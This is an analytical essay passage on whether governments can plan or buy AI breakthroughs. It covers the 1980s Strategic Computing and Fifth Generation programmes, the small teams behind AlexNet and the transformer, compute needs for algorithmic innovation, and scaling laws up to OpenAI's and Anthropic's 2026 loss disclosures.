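Japan's announcement helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, get money from Congress for the Strategic Computing Initiative. The fullest history of the initiative is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which puts its cost at just over $1 billion. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before the work was finished, and never gave the historians complete access to its records.

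Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips and equipment at the bottom would support faster parallel computers, which would run AI software for vision, speech and reasoning. Kahn wanted to fund this base broadly and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for specific products. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought trying to name them in advance was rather futile, but Cooper got his way. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a system to help command a fleet.

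All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply "if... then" rules taken from human specialists. These had worked in narrow fields. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, estimated that it saved $40 million a year by using one to configure customers' orders. But each new system needed its own rules, and researchers had taken 20 person-years to write 475 rules for a program that diagnosed illness. DARPA therefore wanted a general-purpose expert system that could take on a new subject once somebody loaded the relevant knowledge. It also wanted systems to grow from about 2,000 rules to 30,000, and to apply 12,000 rules a second instead of 50 to 100.

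### Three demonstrations

The army's Autonomous Land Vehicle was a large eight-wheeled box with a video camera. In May 1985 it followed a road near Denver for about a kilometre at a slow walking pace, and by November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had far more trouble with vision than anyone expected. Its first road-following program failed outdoors. The second assumed the road was flat, the third could handle hills but not curves, and the fourth could handle curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Shadows, patches of dirt and the low autumn sun confused the system. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher who reviewed the project, called it "too much demo-driven", since the engineers spent much of their time seeking existing techniques that would get them through the next public test. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in 1988.

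The Pilot's Associate was a set of five expert systems meant to track threats, monitor the aircraft and suggest tactics. A team led by Lockheed gave an impressive demonstration in March 1988. DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and produce something for an existing aircraft. The final version passed its official test in 1992, but Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

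Naval battle management went best. DARPA set up a test version at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii and fed it the same data that the real command centre received. Officers tried it, and the developers fixed what the officers disliked. The navy got two expert systems that were useful for planning and analysis. This was probably also the easiest of the three problems to handle with written rules, because an experienced officer can explain many of the rules for assigning ships, whereas nobody could write down the rules for recognising a road.

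### Why Strategic Computing fell short

Roland and Shiman's main explanation is that the parts of Strategic Computing never connected. The demonstrations started at the same time as the research meant to make them possible, so the contractors had to build with existing technology. Managers changed repeatedly, and the historians count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail, which is acceptable when projects are independent. But Strategic Computing was planned as a pyramid, where a failure in the middle also ruins whatever depends on it.

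Better management would not have been enough, though. DARPA hired two start-up companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the general-purpose expert system, and neither succeeded. Funding and engineering did make the computers much faster. By 1988 one of DARPA's parallel machines could sustain billions of calculations a second on large problems, but the AI researchers did not know how to write programs that could turn this power into general intelligence.

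Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, had reached this conclusion early. If researchers lacked the basic idea, he said, "you can't create it by a crash program". He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the Moon, where beating the rowers harder does not help. He cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and favoured parallel computing, which was making progress. The programme shifted towards fast scientific computers and ended quietly in 1993.

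Roland and Shiman close with a contrast to Apollo. They argue that managers can plan a spacecraft because its components exist or are within reach, but that the components of machine intelligence still had to be invented.

### Mobilising behind the wrong method

Both governments chose a method before anybody knew which one would work. They organised research around the assumption that intelligence consisted largely of applying explicit rules to stored knowledge. Few researchers worked on neural networks, the approach that later succeeded. A 1969 book by the American researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had nearly halted work on them in the United States, according to one historian whom Roland and Shiman cite, and Strategic Computing "discounted" them. Schwartz did spend a small part of his budget on neural modelling.

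A state that mobilises behind the wrong method can lose work on alternatives as well as money. The plan draws in researchers who might have tried something else, and its managers then judge them by their progress within the chosen method. Hiring competitors does not necessarily solve this. The two expert-system companies had both grown out of the work of one Stanford scientist, Edward Feigenbaum, and were trying to build much the same thing. The Manhattan Project was better protected against choosing the wrong method because it pursued four separate ones.

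The planners had some grounds for confidence, since expert systems were already making money. They could also write down a route whose steps seemed reasonable, but one of those steps, moving from narrow expert systems to general ones, was an unsolved research problem. The case therefore casts doubt on the idea that having a written route makes AI a known target.

Poor measurements helped to hide this. ICOT measured how fast its machines drew inferences, and DARPA set targets for rules per second. A team could greatly improve either figure without getting closer to intelligence. Speech recognition had a better measure, because researchers could count the words a system got wrong. It was also one of the programme's clear successes and exceeded its numerical targets. Its systems used statistical methods, estimating from data which sounds made up a word and which words tended to follow one another.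 In that respect they were closer to today's language models than the expert systems were, so the programme already contained part of a better approach, although that approach was not central to its work.

Know-how spread easily. ICOT welcomed foreign researchers, including Evan Tick, who describes a year there on an American government grant in his *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). But the project had no working result for others to reproduce. The United States and Britain both responded to Japan's announcement with programmes of their own, years before anyone could tell whether the Japanese approach worked. The Fifth Generation project showed rivals only that MITI believed in its plan, whereas Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could be built.

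Another reading is that the governments were too early. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. Neural networks later succeeded with far more data and compute than anyone had in the 1980s, so a government that had picked them in 1982 would probably have failed too. MITI followed the Fifth Generation with a neural-network project of similar size, according to the encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*, but Japan did not come to lead the field. Being too early would excuse the planners' choice of method, but not their belief that a ten-year plan would be enough. The right choice was still hard to see in 2002, when Roland and Shiman described the 1980s revival of neural networks as a trend that had faded.

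### What the programmes left behind

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the Fifth Generation as basic research for the benefit of the whole world that never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. That defense is hard to reconcile with MITI's original hope of overtaking IBM, and *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* describes the project as an effort to boost Japan's computer industry.

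The stronger defence is that both programmes trained people. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the Japanese project with training a generation of researchers in fields where the country had been weak. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees. This was a real gain, but a looser programme could have trained the same people without betting on expert systems. One example was DARPA's own MOSIS service, which manufactured chips for university researchers whatever they wanted to design. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* notes that MOSIS worked much better than the agency's purchases of expensive computers specialised for AI. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon displaced those machines.

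Both governments were right that AI would need many processors working at once, but their parallel computers did badly. Thinking Machines, which built DARPA's best-known parallel computer, sold about 125 of them, only a tenth to commercial customers, and filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. Programmers found the machines very hard to use. The chips that now train neural networks descend mainly from graphics processors.

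Some supporters say that DART, a program for planning military transport, saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative. Roland and Shiman report this claim but give no calculation to support it. Even if true, it shows that expert systems were useful for logistics, not that they were a route to general intelligence. In his review, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Jonathan Bowen points to what the money might have done elsewhere. Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding in the same years, while DARPA had left networking out of the initiative at the start.

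Autonomous driving, which now works on public roads, looks like the best vindication of Strategic Computing, but the vehicle that lasted was Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab, not the one DARPA had promised the army. Researchers there built it from a Chevrolet van because they wanted somewhere to test risky ideas, and Martin Marietta's vehicle was always being prepared for its next demonstration. A later DARPA programme funded a successor that used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. The next vehicle was a faculty member's Honda Accord, controlled by an ordinary notebook computer.

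## AlexNet, the transformer and the size of the teams behind deep learning

Neural networks, which both governments had mostly passed over in the 1980s, became the leading approach to AI after 2012. Most of the main ideas came from a handful of papers, each by three to eight people using hardware that a well-funded university department could have bought. But small teams alone don't prove that money was never the constraint, or that a state which invents poorly cannot make up for it by spending more.

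### How researchers found the main ideas

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in a yearly contest to label photographs. Programs could make five guesses per picture, and AlexNet missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so a detector that learns to spot an edge in one corner can find edges everywhere. Researchers had used such networks to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. The Toronto team's main contribution was to make one much bigger and still train it in five to six days, using two graphics cards of a type sold for video games. They expected faster chips and bigger datasets to be enough to improve the result further.

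Three people built AlexNet, but they also relied on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million pictures that they could not have made themselves. A much larger workforce, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had labelled the pictures by hand. The ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, and its organisers had supplied a test that everyone in the field accepted.

Translation was a different problem. The neural translators of 2014 compressed a whole sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, from which a second network wrote the translation. A long sentence had to fit into the same space as a short one, so quality fell sharply with length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers for every word instead. Before their network writes each new word, it scores how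 relevant every word of the original is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and works from the weighted average:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here each h is the list for one word of the original and each α is its weight. This weighting is the attention mechanism that transformers also use, and the network learns the weights from examples along with everything else. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, it put most weight on "Area" first and then moved back one word at a time. Attention raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Most of the models took about five days to train and the best took ten and a half, apparently on one graphics card each.

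In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft removed an obstacle to making networks deeper. They reported in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) that a 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on its training examples, although the extra layers could have simply copied their input. They added a shortcut that carries each block's input past the block and adds it to the output, so the block computes y = F(x) + x and only has to learn the correction, F(x). With the shortcuts, the 34-layer network's first-guess error fell from 28.5 to 25.0 percent. A combination of these residual networks, some 152 layers deep, won that year's ImageNet contest with a five-guess error of 3.57 percent. The shortcut adds no parameters and almost no computation. The team trained its smaller test networks on two graphics cards.

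The transformer put attention and shortcuts together. Most translators still read a sentence word by word, and each step had to wait for the one before, which wastes a chip designed to do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the word-by-word reading and let attention do all the work of relating words to one another. For every word, the network computes a query (the information that would help to interpret the word), a key (a label for the information the word carries) and a value (the information itself). It compares each query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

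Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of each key, keeps them from growing too large for training to work well.

The paper has eight authors, who all did the work at Google, and a footnote explains who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the central idea of replacing word-by-word networks with attention, and much of the remaining work was trial and error and programming. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention in the formula above. Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days rebuilding the software, which greatly sped up the research.

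The transformer team trained its models on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, the smaller for 12 hours and the larger for three and a half days. The larger model used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and narrowly beat a combination of earlier networks on English-to-French translation, though those networks had used about 50 times as much compute. A rival with far more compute had therefore worked on the same task and missed the better design.

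### What changed with GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a transformer trained to predict text, at a scale nobody had tried before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, lists 31 authors. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), almost 14,000 times as much as the larger translation model of 2017. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) reports an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 64 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI listed itself as the author of its report on GPT-4, and the credits name more than 200 people.

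| | Year | People named | Hardware or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 2 consumer graphics cards for 5 to 6 days |
| Attention for translation | 2014 | 3 | 1 graphics card per model for 4.5 to 10.5 days |
| Residual networks | 2015 | 4 | 2 graphics cards for the smaller networks |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 8 P100 chips for 12 hours to 3.5 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
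| GPT-4 | 2023 | more than 200 | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A few people could still come up with the idea for a bigger team's project. Brown and colleagues credit seven people with building GPT-3 and its training software and six with making OpenAI's clusters run it efficiently. They credit Alec Radford with first showing that language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving. Between 2012 and 2020, the number of people needed to carry out new ideas grew a lot, but the number who came up with them may have grown very little.

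### Small teams, large teams and disruption

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, found a similar pattern well beyond AI. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and gave each a disruption score based on how later work cited it. If later papers cite a work but none of its sources, it has apparently replaced what came before. If they cite it together with its sources, it has extended an existing line of research. The score is

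D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the work, b the number that cite both the work and its sources, and c the number that cite only the sources. It runs from −1 to 1.

Small teams tended to score higher on disruption. They drew on older and less popular research than large teams did, and their work was recognized later, if at all. Differences in subject explained only a small part of the gap in disruption, and the same person's work tended to be less disruptive on a larger team.

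Later work has cast doubt on the score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, note that reference lists have grown longer over the decades. A paper with a longer list is more likely to cite both a work and its sources, which pushes D towards zero however original the work was. Teams grew over the same period, so some of the link between large teams and low disruption could be due to longer reference lists. The bias matters less when researchers compare papers from the same year, so it probably weakens the finding without overturning it.

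Even if the finding is right, team size doesn't measure resources. The transformer's eight inventors count as a fairly small team, but they worked for one of the richest companies in the world, where colleagues were trying to solve the same problem. The disruption score also cannot show whether small teams produce new ideas because they are small, or whether people with unusual ideas find it hard to recruit others.

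### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides a more systematic one. It lists the 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They range from the transformer to methods for splitting words into pieces, removing duplicate text, calculating with less precise numbers and spreading a training run over thousands of chips.

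For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including versions trained only for comparison, and added them up. Barnett also estimated hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could do. Some figures came from correspondence with the researchers. The estimate for the transformer is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine capable of about 85 trillion operations per second. By the same measure, one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, is more than ten times as fast as that machine.

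Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a short test is enough to show that they work. But two of the nine still needed the equivalent of several hundred H100s for the test.

Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

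But testing new ideas is taking more compute. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5 times a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware capacity grew about 2.1 times a year. The performance that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3 times a year, so falling prices explain only part of the growth in compute use. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The entry that used the most compute, a 2024 paper on training models to predict several pieces of text ahead instead of one, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

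The catalogue's data suggest that the result for eight H100s applies mainly to older ideas. Only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware estimate, and 13 of those fall clearly under the limit. None of the eight innovations from 2024 has a hardware estimate, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, over 1,500 times as much as the transformer. Eight H100s running at full rated speed would need about a year and a half to repeat the set of experiments that used the most compute. As Barnett notes, researchers short of chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner, so some of these ideas might have appeared anyway. Still, the estimate that eight chips would have been enough for half of all innovations probably overstates what a small laboratory could do now.

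The estimates cover only published experiments, so they omit failures and early explorations and are a lower bound on the compute the work used. They also omit most of the later work to check an idea at scale, which can take more compute than developing the idea did. OpenAI's 2022 experiments on training a model to fill gaps in the middle of a text took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to validate the method two years later. The estimates also exclude innovations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept private, and all post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. These last two omissions matter most for judging today's frontier, because the leading companies publish less than they did in 2017 and rely more on post-training.

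Small university groups are a minority in the catalogue. Industry produced 29 of the 36 innovations, and American organisations produced 24, alone or jointly. Six are Chinese, but this share is probably too high, because five are DeepSeek's own work and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite themselves. Llama 3 also uses the sixth, a way to encode the positions of words. Cottier and colleagues found a similar concentration in 2023, when they checked which innovations the ten largest publicly documented language models used. Google's were the most common, followed by OpenAI's at about a third of Google's rate. Either rich companies get more ideas because they spend more, or they hire the people who would have had the ideas anywhere. A state with a large budget could copy the spending much more easily than the hiring.

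### Whether a state can buy ideas like these

A ministry might be able to buy a breakthrough like AlexNet by funding many small teams, though any one team would almost certainly produce nothing. Funding 1,000 three-person teams at $500,000 a year each would take $500 million a year, roughly what it costs to develop one leading model. The few successes on record don't show how good the odds are, because nobody has a list of the three-person teams that tried something equally bold between 2012 and 2017 and failed. There were probably a great many.

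The ministry would have to give up control over the method. Japan and DARPA paid for many researchers in the 1980s, but most had to follow the approach their sponsors chose. By contrast, CIFAR, a Canadian institute that supports long-term research partly with public money, gave Bengio a fellowship, and Hinton had led its programme on neural networks when few others would fund them. AlexNet and attention both came partly or wholly from Canadian universities. This is some evidence that a state can fund new ideas for a modest sum if it doesn't insist on choosing them. It is less encouraging as national strategy, since the companies that gained most from the work were American.

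A state could also wait for someone else's idea and pay to find out how useful it is. In 2017, nearly all anyone could prove about the transformer was that it translated better than earlier models. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that the same design also turned out to predict text and generate images well. Finding out how capable it could become took a training run thousands of times larger. The value of smaller ideas is also hard to judge before they are tested at scale. When He and colleagues published residual networks, another group had just proposed "highway networks", which also used shortcuts but had not yet shown gains at depths of more than 100 layers. A mobilising state is good at supplying the chips and engineers needed to test many ideas at full scale, but it can only test other people's ideas if they publish them.

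Much of the progress since the transformer may have come from better training data rather than brilliant new designs. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining. Patel attributes the better data mainly to improved filtering and better artificially generated text, which a large, competent team can plan to work on. But the comparison starts two years after the transformer, so it doesn't measure how much the discovery of that basic design contributed.

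Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, more directly challenges the idea that invention can't be bought. He argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Douglas has not published the argument, but Patel (2026) describes it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Many researchers had already seen that attention could move information across long texts and make training more parallel. If the ideas were already known and nobody had combined them, the shortage may have been of people trying combinations, not of rare genius.

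The published record mostly supports this, although two years may be too long. Attention for translation appeared in September 2014. Before the transformer, several groups used attention within a single text, a few of them without any word-by-word network, and Vaswani and colleagues list three other designs also meant to reduce step-by-step computation. But the transformer also used an August 2015 method for splitting words into fragments, the residual shortcut from December 2015 and a 2016 technique for keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range. An inventor in mid-2015 would have needed substitutes for all three. Every major part was available by late 2016, so a delay of six months to a year is easier to defend.

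The search was harder than it looks in hindsight. A researcher in 2016 could have combined hundreds of published techniques in thousands of ways, and only somebody who already knew the answer could have picked out these four or five. But more effort would have helped, because researchers could test each combination quickly. The smaller transformer needed only 96 chip-hours, and the translation benchmark showed clearly within a day whether a design worked. More researchers would probably have found the design sooner, and AI systems that can run such experiments themselves would let a state expand the search by adding compute instead of researchers.

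Douglas's argument works best for ideas whose parts already exist and whose value shows up quickly in a small test. The transformer met both conditions. An idea that transformative AI still lacks might not meet both, because it could depend on a component nobody has thought of or outperform existing methods only at enormous scale. More searching might still find it, but the transformer's history is no guide to how much more searching that would take or what it would cost.

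## Scaling laws from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Within three years of the transformer's publication, researchers could predict a much larger model's loss before training it. These predictions are the best reason to regard frontier AI as a known engineering target, because a developer that can calculate how much a larger model will reduce the loss can budget for one.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

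Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known defence of scaling in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. Many chess programmers had tried to encode what grandmasters understand, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton called the lesson bitter because building in human insight satisfies researchers and helps in the short run, but holds the field back as computing gets cheaper.

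The failure of expert systems in the 1980s fits this pattern well. But Sutton's advice covers only the kind of method to prefer, which is search and learning. It would have steered DARPA away from expert systems in 1983, but it would not have given the agency the transformer. Sutton also doesn't think language models are the right application of his lesson. He argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that they are a dead end because they imitate human text instead of learning from their own experience.

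### How the formulas work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate its loss, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

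A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network mattered little. With compute divided well between model size and data, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts loss by about 11 percent, and halving loss takes about a million times as much. These gains were small for the compute required, but predictable enough for OpenAI to build GPT-3.

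The same paper concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model and only a little on more text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

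A developer can't make both penalties tiny, because training compute C is roughly 6ND. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text.

DeepMind tested the formula by comparing Gopher, its largest model at the time, with a new model called Chinchilla. Putting their sizes into the formula gives these results:

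| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for data (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was four times as large as Chinchilla but was trained on far too little text. The fitted scaling law predicts that Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to the loss and its extra training text removes 0.088. When tested, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. It also cost much less to run because it was smaller.

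*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data from one of DeepMind's charts and found that the formula's published constants fitted it badly. The stated error margins were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. With corrected constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still better, but by less than half the margin that the published constants gave. The corrected constants also support DeepMind's advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which the published ones contradicted.

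The formulas were therefore broadly reliable, but errors in their details cost developers a lot of money. Between 2020 and 2022, the leading laboratories trusted the first version and built models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. As is normal for an engineering problem, more careful measurement corrected the error, and anyone could copy the fix once DeepMind had published it.

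The constants also depend on the training method and the kind of text used. A better design or cleaner data lowers the whole loss curve, but scaling laws don't predict when researchers will find such improvements.

### Aschenbrenner's and Altman's confidence

Aschenbrenner based his case for a national AGI project on an earlier essay in *Situational Awareness*. In it, he estimated that the compute used in leading training runs was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, was adding about as much again. The product of the two, which he called effective compute, was growing about tenfold a year.

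By this count, effective compute would be three to six orders of magnitude above GPT-4's by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, and he compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student. He argued that a second such step could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step.

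Aschenbrenner said this required only a belief in straight lines on a graph, but about half of the growth in his line came from research. A government can buy compute, but the forecast also assumes that people will keep finding improvements as fast as they have before. The comparison to school ages is also loose.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that AI had succeeded because deep learning got predictably better with scale, and that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. That November he told an interviewer that OpenAI basically knew what to do to reach AGI, though the work would be hard. In January 2025 he wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood the term. A month later he wrote that developers could apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable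 gains.

Altman was also raising a great deal of money, and a known target is easier to sell to investors than an open problem. He may have had a better reason too, because OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. His confidence probably drew on a method that was not part of the original scaling laws.

### The slowdown in pretraining

While Altman was making these statements, the part of the recipe that scaling laws describe seemed to be failing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead, as companies were reportedly no longer getting large enough returns from bigger pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, in February 2025, and most people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding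 than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released that summer, broke the pattern in which each GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the last.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that the scaling law still held. According to the software company Weights & Biases, OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on private code, because models have often seen public test questions during training. GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4 on this measure. But customers didn't want lower loss for its own sake, and reinforcement learning offered larger gains for less money.

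Those gains were uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures of capability. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

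Anyone who took "scale" in 2023 to mean larger pretraining runs would have predicted the wrong source of progress for the next two years. Sutton's broader idea of spending more compute on general learning methods was a much better guide, since reinforcement learning is one of his favoured examples of such a method. But it was a better guide partly because it is vague enough to cover whatever method turns out to work.

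### OpenAI publishes its loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", learning to predict a very large body of data. He proposes that companies agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

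According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, GPT-4 40 percent and the mathematical model 47 percent. Most tokens are either easy or nearly impossible to predict, so these small average gains presumably come from the tokens in between, where understanding the text helps.

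Most of the fall in loss came in a few months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with steady growth in compute, the decline should have slowed, because each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last.

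In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's perplexity chart, despite being released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Raschka takes the same chart as proof that pretraining never reached a plateau and was merely boring compared with RL. Both are partly right. GPT-4.5 showed that a larger model still had lower loss, but OpenAI did not use that larger scale in the models it sold most widely.

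Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve. The reply came from Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. Loss is an excellent research tool, in the view of Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it leaves out everything a model learns from RL. The Japanese summary oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's post that set loss against an index of overall capability:

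| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but comes third. Loss is therefore a poor guide to how well the finished product works, although it is a good guide to how much a model has absorbed from text.

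It is also hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI now knows that its models gained powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once loss fell below 0.8, but as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but cannot name them.

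### Why loss began to fall faster

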